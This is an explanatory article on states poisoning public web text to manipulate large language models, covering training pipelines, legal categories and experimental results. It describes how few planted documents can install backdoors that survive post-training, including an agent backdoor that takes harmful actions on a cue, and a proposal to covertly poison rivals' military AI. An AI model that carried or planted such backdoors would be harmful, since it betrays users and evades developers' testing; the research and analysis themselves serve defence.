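# State poisoning of public AI training data, as a threat and under international law

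## How web text becomes a model, and the legal terms that matter

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this risk because they learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish, including governments. Researchers disagree about whether a state could really change a foreign model this way, why it would try, and whether any state has done so. Lawyers disagree about how to classify such an operation. International law has categories for armed attack, meddling in another state's affairs, breaches of sovereignty, and espionage, which it mostly leaves unregulated. Planted text fits none of them well.

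Much of the disagreement depends on technical details. To say whether a poisoning operation entered a foreign computer, or when it did harm, one has to know what happens to a web page between its publication and a chatbot's answer.

### From a web page to an assistant

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves a copy of what it finds. The best-known public collection of these copies belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. It releases a new crawl about once a month, usually of more than two billion pages, and makes the archive available for free. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in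 2020. It is only a stand-in for the data the largest companies use today. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these companies' own crawlers may differ in scope and filtering.

Many developers do not reveal what they do with the pages next. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for one family of models. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases, which held 252.6 billion documents. Software extracted the readable text from each page and discarded the code. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which cut the collection by 84.6%. Of the about 38 billion documents that remained, two thirds were exact copies of others. Removing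 the copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion.

Classifiers sorted these pages by topic and scored each for quality, and the scores determined how often a page appeared in the training data, if at all. In one example, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the pages on a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. Ordinary web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. Most of the rest was academic papers and computer code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04%, although Wikipedia is prominent in discussions of the subject.

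None of these steps checks whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it. The filters remove junk. Graf and colleagues point out that they judge whole documents and were not designed to catch hostile insertions. They can therefore keep a fluent page that makes a false claim and reject an honest one that is badly formatted.

The text that remains is the pretraining corpus, the large body of mostly web text from which a language model first learns. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including two short final stages on more carefully chosen material. The resulting model has broad abilities but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into an assistant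 through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for answers that pass some check. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine more days.

An outsider has a better chance of tampering with pretraining data than with post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, observe that developers often check post-training data by hand and curate it heavily, while a pretraining corpus is too big for anyone to verify. Tampering with post-training data would be more potent but harder to arrange. The public can contribute to pretraining data, so a state could poison it without access to anything private. Whether post-training then removes the effects is an empirical question.

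### Learning a page and looking it up

Many assistants also search the web while they answer. In this process, called retrieval, the system fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input for that exchange only. Retrieval does not change the model's learned parameters.

A false page can mislead an assistant through retrieval or training, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which. A page can affect retrieval as soon as a search finds it, and the effect stops when the page disappears or the search tool stops returning it. A page collected for training has no effect by that route until a developer trains and releases a model. After that, removing the page or blocking the site does not change the model, and a full repair may mean training it again from scratch.

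Definitions differ on whether poisoning covers only tampering with training data or also tampering with the sources a system consults in operation. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes both. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, places poisoning at the training stage and, for generative models, lists it separately from indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are contained in material the model processes while in use. The narrower definition is more useful for judging evidence, because a chatbot that repeats a propaganda site's claim may have learned it in training or looked it up while answering, and only the first would show that anyone had changed the model.

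### What a poisoner might want

Belief manipulation is poisoning meant to make a model favour a claim or a party in ordinary use. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models prefer one printer manufacturer to another, or state that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. No special input is necessary, so the bias can reach every user who asks about the subject. Any of those users can also notice it by chance, and a tester who thinks to ask about the subject can measure it.

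A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, such as an unusual string of characters in a user's request. The model otherwise behaves normally, which makes a backdoor hard to find by routine testing. The poisoner also needs someone, or some event, to supply the cue. NIST, whose definitions here concern predictive systems such as image classifiers, notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

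General degradation aims to make a model worse overall. Security researchers call this an availability attack, and Hershkovitz describes its purpose as creating noise and eroding trust. The aims of poisoning can overlap in practice. For example, one of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted degraded a model's output to gibberish whenever the cue appeared. Graf and colleagues instead distinguish adversaries who use the model to reach its users from those who target the model itself. This distinction roughly parallels one in law, where persuading a population and breaking a tool raise different questions.

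### Four ways into the data

The legal arguments often ask whether an operation entered anyone's system, so it helps to sort the routes by that test.

- A state can publish text on a website of its own and leave it for crawlers to collect.
- It can add text to pages that other people run but leave open to the public, such as an encyclopedia that anyone may edit.
- It can acquire a lapsed web address that an existing dataset still lists, so that later users of the dataset download the new owner's material.
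- It can intrude into a dataset or a developer's systems and change the data there.

Only the last of these involves breaking in. Adding text to open pages is the least clear-cut case, because the text does land on someone else's server and the site's terms may forbid automated or deceptive posting, but the owner built the page to accept contributions from strangers. With a lapsed address, the planter owns the site outright and exploits an outdated assumption in the dataset about who controls the address.

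In a related comparison, Hershkovitz writes that cyber operations usually need access to protected systems and influence operations usually need people to see the persuasive content, while poisoning may need neither. But a state that publishes openly has less control than an intruder, who can pick a particular developer. The state cannot choose which developers will collect its text, or whether any will keep it, and Graf and colleagues accordingly describe such an adversary's influence as indirect and probabilistic. The text could just as easily end up in a model developed in the state's own country.

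### Three meanings of "attack"

Computer scientists call all of this attacking a model. They use "attack" for any deliberate attempt to make a system fail, misbehave or leak information. NIST defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The word has no legal meaning in this usage, and even a student who poisons a small model for a class project has carried out an attack.

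International lawyers use "attack" in two other senses, and Schmitt wrote *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* (2012) to warn soldiers and engineers about the confusion. One sense comes from the law on when states may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It gave arming and supplying rebels in another country as an example of force that falls below that threshold. A state can therefore be the victim of unlawful force without having the right to respond with force.

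When Schmitt wrote, it was unsettled where a cyber operation crosses these lines. His test for an armed attack was whether the operation killed or injured people, or damaged or destroyed objects. Corrupting data without such results would generally not qualify. He took this standard to be existing law but found it too narrow for societies that depend on networks, and thought state practice might widen it to cover severe economic or social disruption. By his test, poisoning a chatbot so that it slants its account of a border dispute would fall far short of an armed attack, though poisoning a model whose errors then killed people would at least raise the question of whether one had occurred.

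The other legal meaning comes from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whoever started it. Article 49 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The term is neutral, so a defender's air strike on an invading column is an attack, though normally a lawful one.

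The label triggers a set of duties, which Biggio and Kastelic (2026) summarise in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when its expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to verify targets, choose means that keep civilian harm low, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off an attack that would break the proportionality rule. Some duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians, apply to every military operation. But many of the protective rules apply only to attacks, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a legal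 reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE). Whether those rules apply can therefore depend on whether an operation must cause physical harm to count as an attack or whether disabling something is enough, and governments are divided on this.

### Below the level of force

A poisoning operation that is not a use of force may still break other rules. The *Nicaragua* judgment also defines prohibited intervention as coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Coercion has no agreed definition. *Scenario 01*, CCDCOE's legal analysis of an imaginary foreign campaign against an election, concludes that tampering with the electronic count probably qualifies as coercion, but spreading unverifiable stories about the candidates probably does not.

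Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the people there and any computers and networks, whoever owns them. Some governments, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, hold that sovereignty is itself a rule, so a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. Britain has argued that sovereignty is a principle from which other prohibitions derive, and that it forbids nothing by itself.

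Espionage is the secret gathering of information that another state wants to protect. No treaty bans it in peacetime as such, and states practise it abroad while punishing it at home. However, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an academic restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its drafters thought calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful.

Attribution means showing that a state is responsible for an operation, both in fact (who did it) and in law (whether their conduct counts as the state's). In a 1987 case that CCDCOE cites, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required "reasonable certainty" about the actors and their association with the state.

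Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take against another state that has broken international law, to make it stop and provide reparation. On the prevailing view, which Schmitt shares, they may not amount to a use of force. If the original operation broke no rule of international law, the victim may not take countermeasures and is limited to responses that are lawful anyway, such as protests and many economic sanctions. This is the main practical reason the operation's legal category matters to a government that discovers poisoned text.

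### Planting now, harm later

Planted text has an effect only after a crawler collects it, a developer chooses that crawl and trains a model on it, and the model reaches users who ask the relevant question. The Olmo 3 models, released in late 2025, were trained on web pages no newer than December 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The delay between planting and training can be much longer, because Common Crawl never alters its raw files after writing them, so developers who use an old crawl can still train on a page that has vanished from the live web.

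An operation is preparatory when the state has finished its own part and the harm still depends on what other people do, or on events that may never happen. All poisoning of public text is preparatory to some degree. Backdoors are the most so, because even a released and widely used model stays harmless until the cue appears. Hershkovitz describes a scenario in which poisoned models lie dormant for months or years and respond to conditions found only in a crisis or a war. He compares this to what armed forces call preparation of the battlespace, but concedes that attacks on the successive training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. Whether or not that scenario is realistic, there is ordinarily a delay between the publication of poisoned text and the release of a model trained on it.

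The delay matters legally because several definitions depend on timing. The laws of war apply once an armed conflict is under way, but a state might plant text in peacetime that causes harm in a war years later. A consequence-based test for armed attack has no effects to assess on the day the text is planted. A government that finds the text before any developer has trained on it has evidence of intent but very little else.

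## What a state might gain, and why some doubt it would try

Writers on the subject say a state might poison public training data to influence what chatbots tell people abroad, slow a rival's AI development, prepare hidden faults for a later war, or make a rival distrust its own systems. Most of these writers describe what a state could do, and at least one argues that his own government should do it. They offer very little evidence that any government has decided to.

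### Influencing what foreign users are told

A propaganda site has to attract readers, and they can see whose site it is. If a chatbot's model learns the site's claims, users read them in the chatbot's own words, often with no sign of their source. Hershkovitz points out that people and models also draw on the same references, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against an encyclopedia may therefore be reading the same corrupted page the model learned from.

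The aim here is to manipulate beliefs, and the obvious ways to do it are to publish text openly or add it to pages that anyone can edit. Neither takes much new effort for a government that already publishes news in several languages.

Accusations of state poisoning are common. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) accuses authoritarian governments of using chatbots as tools of manipulation, and Hershkovitz treats the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, as a case of poisoning by a state. Part of the evidence is that chatbots have repeated the network's claims, which indicates something about the sites' effect but not why anyone built them. A government writing for human readers would publish much the same pages as one writing for models, so the intended audience is seldom clear from the text alone.

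### Slowing a rival's AI industry

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, discuss sabotage of China's AI research in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published in 2024 by the Lieber Institute at West Point. They assume that mass data collection gives China an advantage over the United States, and suggest that corrupting the data could impede China's progress without the use of force. They call the idea theoretical and say that they do not advocate it. They are mainly interested in whether it would be lawful.

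This motive implies general degradation, and the historical cases that Corn and Jensen cite show that it needs access to a particular target. In 1916 Germany destroyed war supplies at a depot in New York harbour. In the early 1980s the United States arranged for the Soviet Union to obtain sabotaged software, which by Corn and Jensen's account led to a pipeline disaster. In both cases the saboteur knew whose property would suffer. The closest equivalent in AI is to break into a particular developer's data and change it, because a state that poisons text on the open web cannot choose which developer it harms.

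A state might also slow a rival just by making it spend money on defence. Hershkovitz says that corrupting data is often cheap, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. *Poison the Well*, a policy paper by Falk and Brown from an Australian cyber security research centre, notes that protecting a language model against poisoning may be costly and make it perform worse. It also warns that a loss of trust in AI systems could stall their development. The paper was advising Australian policymakers about a risk, but a hostile state could hope for the same effects.

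### Preparing faults for a later war

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of the AI systems that China and Russia use for reconnaissance and targeting. A drone trained on the poisoned data might fail to recognise American vehicles. American agencies would poison the data in peacetime to gain an advantage once fighting began.

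The plan requires a backdoor or some other narrow fault, and better access than a public web page provides. Conti thinks an engineer working inside the rival's programme would be most likely to succeed, though this is also the hardest and riskiest method. Many of his examples are systems that interpret images or terrain, and planted text would have little effect on them. Public text becomes relevant if armed forces build their planning or intelligence tools on general language models.

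Experimental work supports the idea that a hidden fault can last. Phoenix's *The Larger the AI Model, the Easier It Is to Poison* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes work by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and the AI company Anthropic. They put a backdoor into the pretraining data of three small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that can run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this further training, and ordinary requests never triggered it in tests. In the largest model it worked for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the cue, though the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. They also controlled the training data, which a state relying on public text would not.

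### Making a rival doubt its own systems

Hershkovitz writes that states want to reduce confidence in AI-assisted intelligence and slowly erode trust in automated sensing. Conti expects that commanders who distrust their targeting software would hesitate or go back to slower human judgement.

Poison meant to scare a rival does not have to work. A government that finds planted text, or hears a rumour of it, will struggle to prove that its models are clean, because the methods for detecting poison are weak. The poison could have almost any aim and enter by almost any route, as long as the rival hears about it. This conflicts with the plan to keep faults in reserve for a war, because a backdoor becomes much less useful once publicity prompts the other side to look for it.

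Hershkovitz describes all this in the present tense, as something states already do, but one of the sources he cites for the passage, Conti's article, is a proposal. Of the four real-world cases in his memorandum, only the Pravda network involves a state. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and the other two were demonstrations by researchers. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project that produced the memorandum, which suggests they take the threat seriously but is weak evidence that any state is poisoning training data.

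### What governments say they fear

China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's intelligence service and secret police, has repeatedly warned about corrupted AI data since mid-2025. In July 2025, the ministry said that biased data or manipulated algorithms could make AI a tool for "anti-China hostile forces abroad" to incite unrest, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2025).

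A warning about polluted training data followed in August. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reported it along with the views of Chinese academics. Zhang Xi, a cyber security professor in Beijing, said that China was particularly vulnerable because good Chinese-language text is scarce. By Zhang's figures, Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the data in large-model datasets worldwide, so Chinese developers resort to machine-translated and synthetic text. Zhang also warned of campaigns to plant content that contradicts China's core socialist values, and gave the example of foreign models that had produced separatist text about Tibet. But a foreign model could learn to write such text from what foreigners ordinarily publish about Tibet, without anyone planting it.

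The ministry issued another notice on 21 April 2026, according to Trivium China (2026). In the text carried by Huanqiu's *Polluted Data, Manipulated Rankings*, the ministry said that poisoning was common in cut-throat commercial competition and might even involve espionage, and that foreign forces could easily exploit the cross-border parts of the trade. In further passages reposted in Sina's *The AI You Use Every Day May Have Been "Poisoned"* (2026), the ministry warned that hostile foreign forces may use AI to spread political rumours, and that corrupted data could distort the statistics on which the government bases its decisions. The ministry presents foreign involvement as a possibility and describes no case of it.

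The minister, Chen Yixin, gave poisoning less prominence in a list of six AI risks published in September 2026. On the first risk, which was political, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "hostile forces" use generative AI to "fabricate political rumors". He mentions poisoning only under the fifth risk, saying that it and opaque algorithms may amplify existing social biases, according to the text reproduced in JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security* (2026).

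These warnings also serve a purpose at home. China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese political language, traces how officials added "AI poisoning" to the Communist Party's established vocabulary of ideological threats. In its view, the harm to consumers is real but also helps to justify controls that may go too far.

Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023 that Western models were selective and biased and often ignored Russian culture, and that a foreign monopoly on such systems would be dangerous for Russia. He was complaining about what Western developers choose to train on, not about planted text. In the United States, a national commission on AI warned that even small manipulations of training data could have large consequences, as Corn and Jensen report. American agencies and their foreign partners later issued *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance on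 protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use.

### Cheap, deniable, slow and lasting

Four features are said to make poisoning attractive whatever the motive. One is low cost. Hershkovitz argues that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, and a commercial market in China gives some idea of prices. China Media Project reports that sellers on ordinary shopping sites offer to influence chatbots' recommendations for three months for between 3,600 yuan (about $520) and 32,800 yuan. One seller claimed more than 200 clients in a year. Any government could afford these prices, but they are only a rough guide to the cost of changing what a model has learned, because the services work at least partly through retrieval.

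A state could deny poisoning training data because publishing web pages looks ordinary, and the state can hire contractors to do it. Hershkovitz expects governments to work through private firms and criminals, which would blur responsibility. People who manipulate AI for commercial reasons provide further cover. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor quoted by Zou, thinks attempts to manipulate AI are usually isolated acts, not coordinated conspiracies. If so, a state's planted text would be mixed with much similar material from people unconnected to the state.

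The delay also makes the poisoning easier to deny, because the page may have disappeared by the time a model repeats its claims. The model keeps what it learned, and the experiment with small models suggests that clean post-training may not remove it. But the state cannot speed up the effect, or undo it if relations with the other country improve.

### Whose model learns it

Sceptics used to doubt that poisoning worked. GZERO Media's *Warning*, an article from about 2024, reported that researchers considered the danger "mostly hypothetical". Experiments since then have weakened that objection. The remaining doubts are about whether a government would find poisoning useful, and some of the best support for those doubts comes from Conti, who favours poisoning.

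A state that hopes to slow a particular rival by poisoning public text has a serious problem, because it can't control who trains on that text. Text meant to damage American models could also damage Chinese ones, or those of the poisoner's allies. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable to retaliation because its military and related systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A country that relies on such data has much to lose from poisoning it. It could tell its own developers which pages to exclude, but each person who knew could leak the secret. Writing in the rival's language would target the rival only slightly better, since developers elsewhere also collect text in that language.

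Hidden faults carry less risk for the state that plants them, because it knows the cue that triggers them and can avoid it. However, anyone else who discovers the cue can use it against every model that learned the backdoor, including that state's own.

Lost trust is also hard to confine to one country. Conti acknowledges that poisoning could erode confidence in AI around the world, and accepts this for the sake of national security.

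A government that poisons training data to spread propaganda, such as its own account of a war, wants as many models as possible to repeat it. It loses little if its own models do so too, unless its officials use those models to find out what is actually happening.

### Waiting without knowing

Even after a developer has trained on the text and released the model, the state may not learn whether the operation worked. If the model runs a public chatbot, the state can question it, but the answers may come from documents the chatbot retrieved rather than from its training. The state cannot question a rival's military system.

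This weakens the case for hidden faults in particular. Conti admits that corrupted data would not guarantee an error and may only "statistically increase the likelihood" of one. A commander would be unwise to plan an offensive around a fault that may not exist. The state could check by trying the cue on a public model, but that would reveal the cue to the company running the model. A state trying to make a rival's models worse faces a different problem, which is that developers test models before release and can retrain if they notice the damage. The sabotage may then only delay the developer and make it pay for another training run.

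A state can wait for poisoned data to take effect if its propaganda concerns a long dispute over territory or history, but not if it concerns next month's election. Uncertainty about whether the poison works matters least to a state that wants to spread distrust, because a rival may worry about poison either way.

### Easier ways to the same end

In March 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had an industry insider make up a smartwatch and publicise it online. According to China Media Project, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several chatbots were doing so three days later. Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao (2026), in *Holding the Line on Data Security*, put the first results at two hours and attribute them to retrieval. Chinese media called this poisoning, but it falls outside the narrower definition because no model had to be trained on the false text. A propagandist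 who works through retrieval can see the result the same day and change the text if it fails.

States can also try to influence people directly rather than through AI models. In its July 2025 statement, China's security ministry said it had uncovered Western countries and other foreign actors running large numbers of social media accounts to inflame disputes over gender and labour.

A country with a strong AI industry can export its own models instead of trying to poison foreign ones. Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a contest between the United States and China over which information controls will accompany the AI systems they export, as Chinese models that anyone can download gain users in developing countries. China Media Project examines the political bias already built into China's models. A government with influence over a developer can check a model's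 answers about Taiwan before anyone abroad uses it, and does not have to rely on a foreign company collecting the right web page.

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI has alternatives to poisoning that are at least as good. Chen Yixin listed trade blacklists, technology controls and closed systems as what holds back AI development in countries like China. A government can direct measures like these at named companies and see fairly soon whether they are working. Conti himself prefers using a human agent to plant a fault inside a military system.

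For propaganda, these alternatives remove much of the reason to make a special effort to poison training data, but a government can do both. A crawler can collect a page written for human readers or for a chatbot's search tool, and a developer can later train on it without the government that published it doing anything more.

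## How much poisoned text it takes to change a model

A single web page is a tiny part of a model's training data and will rarely change the model noticeably. To find out how many pages it takes, researchers train their own language models on data they have poisoned. In these experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor. There is much weaker evidence about what it takes to change a model's account of a war or a border dispute, which is what most propagandists would want.

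In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so they tested how poisoned text affects a model trained on it but not whether a state could get that text past a developer's filters.

### One token in a thousand

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data outlasts post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then used only clean data to turn the models into assistants.

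The researchers tested four effects, each in separate models. Three were backdoors, meant to make a model respond to a cue in the prompt by producing gibberish, repeating private text from its instructions, or complying with a harmful request. The fourth was belief manipulation. All except compliance with harmful requests measurably outlasted post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked best. Some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the cue, and wrote as well as clean models when it was absent. Models with the harmful-request backdoor were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, although the cue often made their answers incoherent.

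The researchers then tested smaller doses, but only for the gibberish attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect clearly persisted at 0.001%. They did not look for the smallest dose that would manipulate beliefs.

The researchers counted an effect as persistent if they could measure any difference from a clean model, which is a lower bar than a poisoner would set. They also trained the models on only about 5% of the text used for the full-scale versions. They suspect the models were too weak to learn to comply with harmful requests, a more complicated behaviour that a better-trained model might have learned.

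### 250 documents

Researchers at the time usually described the dose as a percentage of the training data. On that view, a larger corpus is harder to poison, because the poisoner needs more text as the corpus grows. A dose of 0.1% means a billion tokens of poison for every trillion tokens in the corpus.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when a model trains on more text. The team, which included staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also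 trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish in response to a cue. The team measured it by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is under a language model's predictions. A rise of 50 when the cue appeared meant the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the backdoor failed.

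Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were about as easy to poison as the smallest, so the percentage did not decide the outcome.

The team found the same pattern in other settings. It took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poison that made it switch from English to German on a cue. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch languages in the same way. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 samples or 100,000. In a curve fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the logarithm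 of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows. The team warns that other curves could also fit the data.

### Why the count matters

If a state has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, it must publish more text every time developers enlarge the dataset. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the same few hundred keep working as the dataset grows, and the state has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow. One person could easily write 250 documents, while writing a billion tokens and getting developers to collect them would be a large operation, even for a government.

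The team suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison in more clean text. It probably also helps that clean text almost never contains the backdoor's cue, so the model rarely sees anything that contradicts what the poison taught it. A poisoned claim about a famous war is different, because a web corpus contains a lot of other text about that war.

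### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the experiment with small agents that Phoenix reported. In it, the cue makes the agent take a particular harmful action on a user's computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the data.

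The 92.7% success rate that Phoenix reported, over 32 attempts at each prompt, is the highest of several. In a single attempt, the largest model took the harmful action 50.9% of the time. With a different kind of cue, the rate over 32 attempts fell to 10.5%. The way the poisoned documents were written mattered even more, so their number alone is a poor guide to their effect. A second style, used at the same dose and with the more effective cue, succeeded for only 3.2% of prompts.

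Smaller numbers of poisoned documents worked much less well. In the largest model, with the less effective cue, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 0.8% and 2,500 produced 1.4%. The researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance, since they ran each test only once. In five runs across the three model sizes, the backdoor never worked with 250 documents, the number that had been enough for the gibberish attack.

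These runs also give less support to the idea of a constant count. With the less effective cue, attacks using 50,000 documents succeeded for 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Chance could explain much of this variation. Even at the full dose, where the researchers repeated each test three times, the middle model's success rate with the more effective cue ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The constant count is well established for gibberish and for switching languages, but whether it holds for anything more complicated is an open question.

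Even so, standard tests of ability would be unlikely to alert developers to the poisoning, because poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on them in the experiment. A filter would also have to catch nearly all of the poisoned text, because a small amount was enough to change the model.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from their 250 documents survives post-training. In the experiment with German, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team then imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 of these examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

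But that training directly targeted the planted behaviour. A real developer does not know what a poisoner has planted, and will train against it only if it resembles something the developer already discourages. This may be why safety training defeated the backdoor for harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but not the one for gibberish. Developers train every assistant to refuse dangerous requests, but have no particular reason to train it on how to respond to a meaningless string of characters.

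In Hu and colleagues' agents, the first stage of clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. The largest models took the harmful action for an average of 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after this stage, which taught them to work as agents. The researchers think the models had learned the association earlier but had not yet learned the format for acting on it. A developer who tests a model only before post-training could therefore miss a backdoor that appears later.

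The smallest dose known to survive post-training is larger than the smallest dose that works. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly survived at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can leave a lasting backdoor in a finished assistant.

### Whether the numbers apply to beliefs

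Belief manipulation has to work without a cue, and usually on a subject that other people also write about.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this can work. They planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, always favouring the false answer in the factual ones. After post-training, the poisoned models leaned towards the planted side in both groups, even when the questions used new wording. But the poisoned text had answered the same comparisons that the researchers later tested, whereas an article about a war would seldom answer the exact question a user later asks. The researchers also judged success by which of two prepared answers the model rated as more probable, rather than by what it would write in reply to a user.

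Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a smaller dose of poisoned text in medicine, where reliable writing is plentiful. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises their *Nature Medicine* study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The team, led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, planted false medical articles in The Pile, a public training dataset that includes a large collection of medical research. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in about 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Producing the text was easy, since the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours.

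A rise of 4.8% means that the model gave harmful answers only somewhat more often, which is far from consistently arguing against vaccines. The figure comes from one size of corpus, so it can't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a much larger one. Such an effect could still be hard to notice. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which models corrupted with medical misinformation could still do well on common benchmarks.

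Planted preferences may also fade more in larger models. In a test by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept under 15% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the smallest kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which worked better in larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but they are a reason not to assume that planted beliefs behave like backdoors.

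### A false answer and what follows from it

Changing a model's answer to a question about a fact does not necessarily change how the model uses that fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models, with between 0.5 and 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities, using 1,000 statements for each false capital. When tested directly on the fact, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases.

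The researchers then had the models play a guessing game. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of models trained on true statements. Accuracy fell by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mix of true and false answers could lead to a third city that was also wrong.

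Direct questions also missed some of the damage. Some models still preferred the true capital when tested directly but gave answers in the game that led to the false one. Later training on the truth restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. An auditor who only asks a model whether a claim is true could therefore overestimate the damage or miss it.

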